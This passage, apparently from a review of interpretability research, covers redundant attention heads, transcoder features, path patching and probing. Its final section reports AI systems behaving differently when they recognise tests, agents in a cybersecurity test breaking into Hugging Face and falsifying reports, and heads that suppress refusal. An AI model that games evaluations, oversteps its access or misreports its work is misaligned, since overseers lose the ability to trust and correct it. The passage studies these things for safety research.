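Another approach replaces the heads themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 small units replace the 12 heads in each layer. A unit attends to other positions as a head does, but it writes along only one direction. Its activation at position *i* is:

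*z*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ (*w* · *x*ⱼ), summed over positions *j* up to *i*

*A*ᵢⱼ is the unit's attention weight, *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and *w* is the direction the unit reads. Only the 64 most active units on each token contribute to the output.

He and colleagues then worked out how much each original head in Pythia contributed to each unit. About half the units got at least 90% of their output from one head. A quarter needed two heads to reach that level, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for units spread over several heads, about 25%. One unit that copies the word "you" came almost equally from two induction heads in layer 5, so ablating one of them would remove only about half of the unit's usual input.

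It is less certain whether such units reveal anything that individual heads do not. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *HeadVis* that they have no confirmed example, in a real language model, of an attention feature spread across several heads. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The "you" unit would probably not qualify, since both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. This distinction matters less for ablation, because two heads that are easy to interpret can still back each other up.

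Luger and colleagues also describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three apparently unrelated jobs. It helps measure the width of a line of text, connects the pieces of long words, and connects the two parts of years such as 1776. Ablating the head would disrupt all three jobs, but smaller units of analysis could separate them because the head can write each result in a different direction.

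But the smaller units can divide a single behaviour too finely. Luger and colleagues note that copying involves many output directions, so methods whose units write only one direction split it into many units. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list separate units for copying "you", last names and abbreviations, and three units in layer 6 all labelled "abbreviations in parentheses". The method also decomposes one layer at a time, so if a later head takes over from an earlier one, as B does from A, the two will appear as separate units and the redundancy will remain.

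### Planning features in models of different sizes

Features make it easier to compare models of different sizes, because researchers can look for the same concept without matching individual heads. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used features to compare five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to find out whether a model represents a word it has not yet written and uses that representation to choose the words that come before it.

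One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the models in between improved steadily with size.

Hanna and Ameisen built a feature graph for each prompt and looked for planning features. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. Zeroing these features made "an" less likely when a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely when the model had failed to choose it. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models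 tended to choose anyway.

When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all other features frozen, the planning features' effects became much weaker. The "accountant" feature therefore acts partly through later features that promote "a" or "an", not only by directly raising the score of "an". In this case, later parts of the model add to a feature's effect instead of offsetting it.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The larger model may have more active features because it has spare capacity for the task, or because its transcoders split the same concept more finely. The ablations removed all of an example's planning features together, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the effect of a single feature shrinks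 as models grow.

Longer plans were harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines for rhyming couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to complete. The models chose a rhyme in advance but did not plan most of the line around it. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had found a "rabbit" feature that shaped the line as well as its last word.

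The couplets also show why frozen attention is a problem. Near the end of the second line, the models attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme. An ordinary feature graph shows that the heads retrieved the rhyme but not what caused them to, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish the cause with separate interventions. They describe their work as the largest feature-circuit study of open models to date, and it stops at 14 billion parameters because few larger open models have transcoders.

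### Redundancy among features

A single function can also be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, and larger transcoders had more specialised features.

This is called feature splitting, and it can recreate the problem of the ten heads, because zeroing one "say during" feature removes only that feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues address this by grouping similar features and changing a whole group at once. They group the features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. The result depends on the researcher recognising which features belong together, much as joint head ablation depends on choosing the right heads.

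Similar features also recur from layer to layer. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive Copenhagen features when each layer had its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1, which made the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph hides a process that might keep the answer stable when one step fails.

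Some apparent redundancy may come from the transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined a prompt on which Gemma 3 4B translates a foreign word as "red". For one transcoder, the graph included three features whose strongest examples all contained only the word "red". Two of these features were weakly aligned with the same neuron and split its activity. Counting features would suggest three sources for the answer, though two of them draw on the same part of the original model.

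### What the features miss

Transcoders also leave part of the computation unexplained. The largest ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an attribution graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which affect features but have no incoming links. The graph would not show a backup inside an error node, and the backup could not respond to a change elsewhere in the rebuilt model because the error terms are fixed.

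The researchers could usually, but not always, still find interesting mechanisms. One request for malware used scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Changing the method may not remove these gaps, since He et al. found that their attention units and SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens and in similar directions.

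### Features that last for one layer

Adding up feature contributions can also mislead because the next layer may remove what a feature has just written. Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers opposing each other in five model families, with an average cosine similarity of −0.2. At that similarity, the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one's output if both write vectors of the same length.

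The opposition occurs mostly between adjacent layers. Layers further apart mostly write in unrelated or similar directions. Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer fully reverses some of the directions written by the layer before it and reinforces a smaller set. They interpret this as one layer writing candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit.

Models learn to do this during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. The number of corrections also varies with the text. Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the similarity between neighbouring layers fell below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the network, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Tokens later in a long text had more, which fits the idea that corrections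 help with tokens whose meaning depends on context.

When two layers cancel each other, this is erasure rather than backup. Attribution to the first layer's feature alone overstates its net influence, so the smaller effect of ablating it is the better measure.

Patrawala and colleagues argue that cross-layer transcoders have an advantage here because their features span neighbouring layers. A cross-layer feature could represent only the part that survives. But as with the Copenhagen features, a graph that shows only the net result would hide the original model's intermediate steps.

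### Do features repair one another?

Testing for self-repair between features requires ablating them separately and together, with attention free to change. None of the language-model feature studies described here reports the full comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports part of it. The study selected SAE features that seemed to help a model learn a task from examples in the prompt, then ablated them together at the final position. On one task, removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine equally active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

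The rest of the model could not compensate for the loss of those nine features. But without the effect of removing each one separately, we cannot tell whether each mattered on its own or whether they had been compensating for one another. On another task, with a different type of SAE, removing five selected features left accuracy at 95.7%, only slightly below the 98.3% when random features were removed. The drop may be small because other features compensated or because the five did little to begin with.

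*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measured compensation among model components, rather than SAE features, by ablating them both individually and together. In models trained to sort, ablating a set of components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint effect ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training runs, so the amount of redundancy may depend heavily on chance.

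The closest test with features used a model of gene activity in single cells, not a language model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that ablating two features from the same biological pathway always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74 across 20 pairs. The paper calls this redundancy, but backups such as heads A and B produce the opposite result, a combined effect larger than the sum. We would expect a ratio below 1 if two features lie on the same route, because removing either one already does much of the damage. The result therefore counts against mutual backup in those pairs.

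## Paths, subspaces and whole layers as units

Besides heads and features, researchers also study single routes between heads, the few directions that heads use to pass signals to one another, and whole layers. Each choice avoids part of the redundancy problem, but backups can still hide a contribution in all three.

### Path patching

A head can affect the output by several routes, and ablating it changes all of them at once. Path patching changes one route at a time. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the circuit for indirect object identification, using an original prompt and a second prompt with three unrelated names. To test the route from a sending head to a receiving head's query, they did the following:

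1. Run both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sending head its output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. MLP layers and normalisation steps respond freely.
3. Record the query that the receiving head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query, and let everything after it respond.
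5. Compare the margin with the original one.

The same steps work for a head's keys or values, and for the residual stream at the end of the model. For the residual stream, the result is close to the sender's direct effect, but MLP outputs can still change in response to the sender.

Path patching can separate effects that partly cancel. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token heads appear to raise the margin through the S-inhibition heads' values and lower it through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Ablating a duplicate-token head would show only the net effect.

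It can separate a head's contribution from self-repair in the same way. In the example of heads A and B, suppose that an earlier head, S, determines where A attends. Without S's signal, A contributes nothing.

| Change | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|
| Ablate A | −0.6 |
| Patch the route from A straight to the output | −2.0 |
| Patch the route from A through B | +1.4 |
| Patch the route from S to A's query | −0.6 |

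The second and third rows split the misleading −0.6 into its two parts. But the last row understates S, because B's output can change in response once A fails. The further a head is from the output, the more heads come after it that can compensate.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version that removes this problem by giving every route through the model its own copy of the input. A researcher can then change the route from S through A to the output without changing the route from S through A and B, and the margin falls by the full 2.0.

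Neither version reveals a dormant backup in the intact model, because the backup's paths carry almost no signal. Wang and colleagues found their eight backup name movers only by removing the name movers and repeating the path patching. After the removal, one of the two heads that normally lower the correct name's score began to raise it.

### When a few paths seem to be enough

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test a whole explanation. They list the paths that should matter, feed all the other paths a different text, and measure how much the output changes. If the list is complete enough, the output should stay the same.

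They tried this on induction in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the textbook account, a previous-token head tells the induction heads where to look, and the induction heads read everything else directly from the token vectors. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, this account explained 28.2% of their effect. The researchers then added three kinds of path:

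- Paths through first-layer heads that attend to the token they are on raised the figure to 48.6%.
- Paths that let the model match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.
- Paths that let one head repeat earlier words without any match raised it to 73.5%.

The first addition is a mild form of redundancy. A token's identity reaches the induction heads both directly and through first-layer heads, so even a two-layer model has parallel routes for the same information.

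A short list of paths can also pass the test while leaving out paths that the model uses, because the test shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three decide the result, so a list of three explains the output perfectly and the other two look unimportant.

This affects how to interpret another of their results. GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-" with a larger number. Keeping the paths through only two heads recovered 72.8% of this behaviour, and keeping those through eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. The other 136 heads may be irrelevant, or some may also contribute to the behaviour but not be needed when the eight are kept.

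### The number of paths

Paths are also far more numerous than heads. In a model with *L* layers of *H* heads, the number of pairs in which one head can send to a later one is:

pairs = *H*² × *L*(*L* − 1)/2

A head can affect any head in a later layer, which gives GPT-2 small 9,504 sender-receiver pairs and Pythia-6.9B 507,904. Pythia-6.9B has 7 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 53 times as many pairs. Each pair has three channels, because the sender can affect the receiver's queries, keys or values. GPT-2 small has about 380,000 routes through three heads, and Pythia-6.9B has about 163 million.

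Researchers rarely need to test every pair. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, testing only the senders to heads they had already found. This requires fewer tests, but such a trace stops wherever a backup head masks the effect of the next head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and left open whether the method would scale to the largest models.

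Another way to save computation is to look for connections in the weights. The score that Wang used in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* to group heads into communities does this for each pair:

score = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

*W* is the sender's copying matrix, *R* is the receiver's matrix for one of the three channels, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Scoring every channel between heads took 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B on one GPU.

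These scores have an advantage for finding backup heads, because a head has the same weights whether it is dormant or active. But they show which heads could communicate, not which ones do so on a given prompt. They also leave a long list of candidates. Wang's statistical test kept 1,051 of 28,512 channels in GPT-2 small (3.7%) and about 115,800 of 1.5 million in Pythia-6.9B (7.6%).

### Shared directions between heads

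Two heads that communicate may use only a small part of what each can read and write. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these narrow channels in GPT-2 small. When they scored whole heads, pairs known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix into 64 simple parts:

*W* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *s*₆₄*u*₆₄*v*₆₄ᵀ

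Each part reads from one direction and writes to one direction, with a strength *s*. Scoring the parts separately gave much clearer results. In one S-inhibition head, a single part matched a name mover's query far better than the other 63, scoring five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads each relied on one or two parts, and a duplicate-token head used two parts to reach the S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues did not find such a narrow channel between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads.

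The S-inhibition heads mostly signal position. The researchers replaced one head's output with a vector along that head's main direction. When the vector pointed one way, the name mover avoided the first name in the sentence. Reversing the vector made it avoid the second. The vector came from the weights, so it contained nothing about the names.

This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and found that:

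margin ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

The position and name signals are each 1 when normal and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, but the name signal also has an effect.

### Several heads on one channel

Redundancy remains if researchers remove only one head's part of a channel. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the main part of one S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by only 7–14%, because the other heads were still sending much the same signal. For one of the four heads, the effect was weak.

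Changing the channel itself had a much larger effect. Swapping the signal along these directions between closely matched prompts reduced the margin by 97.5% and made the model switch to the other name in 35% of cases. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since swapping can reverse a signal while deleting only removes it. But we would expect the second result if several heads share a channel.

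Experiments of this kind can produce what Makelov and colleagues call a subspace illusion, in which changing a direction affects the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues compare their result with two from that work. A baseline raised the margin by 8% and never switched the answer, while a direction optimised for the task lowered the margin by 111.5% and switched 45.1% of answers. Merullo and colleagues' directions came close to the second result, and they take this as support for the view that these directions are a primary mechanism for choosing the name. The size of the effect is not enough to establish this, because a direction that acts through a normally unused pathway can also change the output.

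The same channel helps the model pick items from a list. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. Moving the signals of three S-inhibition parts together could direct the name mover to any object in a short list. When the list had about ten objects, the regions for different positions became small and broken up.

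Choosing the region that matched the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the normal accuracy with four. This requires knowing the answer's position, so it demonstrates control over the mechanism but is not a practical fix.

Merullo and colleagues relied heavily on others' earlier findings about GPT-2 small. They also could not properly compute the query and key scores for models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, such as Pythia and most recent models.

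### Deleting two directions everywhere

Wang went further and deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer. This removes whatever any head writes along them, including a backup that nobody has identified. The method has three steps:

1. **Find widely used directions.** Score each direction by how strongly all the heads' query, key, value and output matrices, along with the matrices for input and output tokens, read or write it. Keep the top ten.
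2. **Choose two that carry position.** Induction depends on where tokens are, so keep the two directions that carry the most information about position relative to token identity. For Pythia, Wang estimated the position information from the model's activations on random tokens.
3. **Delete them.** Before every layer, and again before the final scores, replace the residual stream *x* with *x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*, where the columns of *V* are the two directions.

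The table shows the effect on copying a repeated block of random tokens. Losses are in nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms.

| Model | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Loss on first block, before and after | Loss on repeat, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 12.56, 12.84 | 0.25, 11.89 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 12.57, 13.69 | 0.23, 11.54 |
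| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 12.54, 12.48 | 0.26, 10.25 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 28.15, 30.95 | 9.79, 30.18 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 12.76, 15.63 | 0.47, 13.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 12.76, 16.78 | 0.34, 15.47 |

In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of copying, which made the heads look unimportant. Deleting directions avoids this problem, and deleting just two out of 1,024 destroyed 82.5% of copying. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3.0% in any of the six models.

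The 8.6-nat rise in Pythia-6.9B's loss means that the model gives the right next token about 5,400 times less probability on average. A model that treated all of its roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would have a loss of about 10.8, so the damaged model is probably doing little better than guessing. Copying would be hard to preserve in a model that can barely predict text.

Some of the damage seems specific to copying. Wang also deleted the two coordinates of the stream with the largest activations, which raised the loss on ordinary text by a similar 8.4 nats but destroyed only 36.5% of copying. However, deleting the two directions along which activations vary most destroyed 84.5% of copying and raised the loss by 8.2 nats, nearly the same as deleting the chosen pair. We therefore cannot treat the chosen pair in Pythia-6.9B as a dedicated channel for copying. Many parts of the model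 use these directions, and deleting them breaks more than copying.

The deletion was more selective in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where the loss on the first block hardly changed. Even there, removing chosen heads could be more precise. Removing the 30-head induction community from GPT-2 small had eliminated 94.7% of copying, slightly more than the deletion did, while raising the loss on ordinary text by only 0.5 nats.

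A more selective test would delete the directions only at the layers and positions where induction heads read them. Choosing those layers and positions requires some knowledge of the heads, which deleting the directions everywhere was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Removing whole layers

Ablating a whole attention layer removes any backups in that layer, but later layers can still compensate. Head B is in a later layer than head A, so B could still take over if A's whole layer were removed. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect by ablating entire attention layers, so using layers as the unit does not prevent self-repair.

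Removing MLP layers one at a time can also understate their importance. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on indirect object identification when they removed any one MLP layer after the first, but could no longer do the task when they removed all of those layers together.

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied this in five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and in small models trained on number sequences. A sequence might begin 46, 47, 49, 52, with some numbers replaced by zeros, and the model had to give the correct next number. This differs from self-repair because the undamaged numbers still contain enough information to work out the rule.

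To see where recovery happened, Garg and Beck restored the model's normal activations at some positions and measured the effect on the right answer. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had more effect. Near the final layer, almost all of the effect came from restoring the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

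They then tested whether recovery depended on particular heads. This test used only the 10-layer model, which has 4 million parameters, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. In one layer at a time, they made four, six or all eight heads attend equally to every earlier position, then averaged the results over the ten layers.

| Share of numbers replaced | Accuracy with normal attention | Accuracy with one layer's attention made uniform |
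|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

No single layer's attention pattern was essential. If disrupting one of the ten layers had reduced accuracy to zero, the average in the first row could not have been higher than 90%.

Garg and Beck conclude that recovery draws on information accumulated in the residual stream and does not rely on any specialised head. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that the heads do the work collectively, since without MLPs only they can move or combine information between positions. Disrupting one layer leaves the other nine intact, and a head with uniform attention still passes on an average of what came before. Garg and Beck also do not report the same test on undamaged sequences, so the redundancy may be a feature of the task in general and not of recovery.

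They call the recovery spontaneous because they trained the model only on undamaged sequences. But they also used dropout, one suggested cause of self-repair, so the training was not entirely free of damage. The model could initially lose 40% of the numbers before its accuracy fell to 50%. After further training on damaged sequences, with half of the numbers replaced, it could lose 90%.

### Reading a layer's state

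Some methods try to read or change the information in the residual stream after a layer. The stream at that point already combines the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so these methods don't need to identify what each one contributed.

| Method | What researchers build it from | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layer states with labels, such as "true" or "false" | Accuracy on states it has not seen |
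| Steering vector | Layer states from two contrasting sets of prompts | Whether adding it changes the model's behaviour as intended |
| Activation oracle | Layer states paired with questions and answers, or with nearby text | Whether its answers are right on new kinds of questions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Layer states without labels | How well another model can rebuild the state from its description |

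**Linear probes** are the simplest. A probe learns one direction *w* and an offset *b*, and turns a state *x* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Garg and Beck trained probes to predict whether a language model would fail on a damaged prompt, using only the model's state after its first layer. On average, the probes gave a prompt that led to failure a higher risk score than one that did not 78% of the time. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, depending on the model. These figures combine mildly and badly damaged prompts, so part of the probes' success may come from detecting how badly a prompt was damaged.

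Another set of probes could detect almost perfectly whether a prompt was damaged at all. That information was present whether or not the model later recovered, so finding it in a layer's state does not show how the model used it.

**Steering vectors** test what happens when researchers add information. The usual method is to average a layer's states over prompts with some property, subtract the average over prompts without it, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

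*x* → *x* + α*v*

A good check on steering compares its effect with that of a random vector of the same length and looks for damage to unrelated abilities. Merullo and colleagues used a similar method to move the name mover's attention, although they took their vectors from the weights. Steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction. Like denoising, it tests whether a signal is sufficient, so it does not show that the model normally depends on it.

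**Activation oracles** are language models fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). The standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied training data consistently improved the results.

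One test used a model trained to play a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle could name both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations. This is a stronger test than asking about a word in the prompt, since the secret word never appears in the text.

Oracles are still hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, which could make it look as if it had read the model's internal reasoning. In the guessing game, an oracle that recovered enough of the hints might work out the word itself. The paper recommends better conversation data, text written by the model under study, a stronger activation signal, and activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that the largest gains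 will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

**Natural language autoencoders** train without labels by compressing the state into text. One model writes a description of the state, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from it. Training rewards a close match, but a close match shows only that the description carries useful information, not that every statement in it is true. A description that mostly repeats the prompt might also allow a good reconstruction, and activation oracles have much the same problem.

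### Why redundancy helps a reader

Redundancy makes a layer's state easier to read. In the earlier example, ten heads each write 0.3 along one direction. If each head also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single head's signal is as large as its noise. The noise in the sum of all ten has a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the combined signal of 3.0 is about three times as large as the noise. A researcher can read the sum with a probe without knowing how many heads contributed.

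The same redundancy makes it harder to identify what causes the behaviour. Suppose a layer holds the answer along two separate directions, *u* and *v*, and later layers can use either one. A probe trained on this layer might learn only *u* and still be almost perfectly accurate. If researchers delete *u*, the model still answers correctly by using *v*, and they may wrongly conclude that it never used *u*.

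Training a new probe after deleting *u* would reveal *v*, as long as the second copy is also encoded linearly. Researchers could then delete both directions and see whether the behaviour stops. This would still miss a later head that recomputes the answer from earlier positions, because that copy is only created after the probed layer.

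## Finding safety-relevant mechanisms when heads are redundant

Safety researchers use interpretability to detect an unwanted behaviour, explain it, remove it, or show that a model does not have it. Redundant heads often make the behaviour easier to detect, but they make it harder to remove or rule out.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Effect of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a behaviour | A signal that predicts the behaviour on new prompts | Often helps, because the signals from several heads add up |
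| Explaining it | A mechanism that predicts how the output responds to specific changes | Makes an account of any one head incomplete |
| Removing it | The behaviour stays away on new prompts, and other abilities survive | Hurts, because a backup can restore the behaviour |
| Showing that it is absent | A search that would have found the mechanism if it existed | Hurts, because backups can hide a mechanism from the search |

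### Positive and null results

A large effect from ablating a head is usually stronger evidence than no effect. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a model uses a certain head when it deceives users. If it does, ablating the head has a large effect only 40% of the time, because backups often hide its role. If it doesn't, the ablation still has a large effect 5% of the time, because the replacement does damage of its own. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives:

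probability after a large effect = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

probability after a null result = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39

The large effect raises the probability from 50% to 89%, while the null result lowers it only to 39%. If backups were rare and ablation revealed the head 95% of the time, a null result would lower the probability to 5%.

Testing more heads one at a time helps less than we might expect, because redundancy can hide every head in a mechanism at once. Null results from 1,000 single-head ablations are therefore not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

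Large effects also need checking. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For a head ablation, comparing the effect with that of ablating random heads provides part of this test.

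### Detecting evaluation awareness

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to a safety finding that did not need a list of heads. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

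Anthropic's researchers responded by subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness. With this signal weakened, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The original 0% had therefore understated how often the model would misbehave when it did not suspect a test.

The method acts on the residual stream, so the researchers did not need to know which heads had detected the test, or how many. But Nanda and colleagues describe the correction as partial, and the model may still have recognised some tests, so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The figure is most informative alongside the usual comparison with random vectors.

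If steering had changed nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been well behaved or might have represented the test along a second direction that the vector missed.

Later work found evaluation awareness more directly, by translating a layer's state into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The text revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

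Signals like these could help when a model's written reasoning is unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR judged about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to contain successful small-scale falsifications by the agents. He found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's.

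### Explaining a behaviour through features

An explanation has to describe what causes the behaviour, but it doesn't have to depend on any one head. In a November 2025 update, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds correct answers from people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly in their ordinary version, but only 48.1% correctly when a statement of harmful intent came first, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

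The researchers traced the change to how certain features affect attention. Features that detect harm are active at positions the heads could attend to, and a refusal feature is active at the position they attend from. Together, these features lower the attention scores for the correct answer, so the heads that would normally retrieve it attend to other positions.

This explanation could hold even if several heads do the same job, because it identifies the features that affect them all. It does not show whether other heads would take over if these failed. Anthropic presents the findings as preliminary.

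### Heads that suppress refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for individual heads to explain why some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, comply with harmful requests. Of the ten models they studied, five had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and five by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

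They first trained a linear probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, to predict refusal from the model's final-layer state. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples, and its output gave a refusal score for every token in the model's reasoning.

In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned ones. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They conclude that the models recognise the harm and intend to refuse until something suppresses that intention.

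The evidence for recognising harm is stronger than the evidence for an intention to refuse. Every refusal in the training data followed a harmful request and every normal answer followed a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead of an intention to refuse.

To find out which heads caused the drop, the researchers passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately:

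head score = *w* · (head's output) + *b*

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's direction and offset. Like other measures of direct contribution, this score avoids the problem of backup heads but can miss heads that act through later heads. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Yin and colleagues called these refusal suppression heads.

They then set these heads' outputs to zero, rescaling what remained to keep the text coherent. Ablating 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Without ablation, two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers between 19% and 38% of the time on the same two tests. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at this setting because removing too many heads can make the output collapse.

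The paper is unclear about what the 3% refers to. In one passage it is a share of the suppression heads, while in another 1%, 3% and 10% are the thresholds for choosing them. The second reading seems more likely, and would mean removing about 31 of the 1,024 heads in the model based on Llama-3.1-8B.

Self-repair does not undermine this result the way it undermines a null one. If other heads had begun to suppress refusal more strongly, they would have reduced the ablation's effect, so the improvement is what remained after any such compensation. The missing controls are a more serious problem. Yin and colleagues give no results for removing random heads and don't report whether the ablated models also refused more harmless requests.

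They list self-repair among the limits of ablation, along with the risk of harming other abilities when a head serves several purposes. Changing heads while a model runs also requires special software. They mainly studied attention heads, so MLP layers may also contribute to the cliff.

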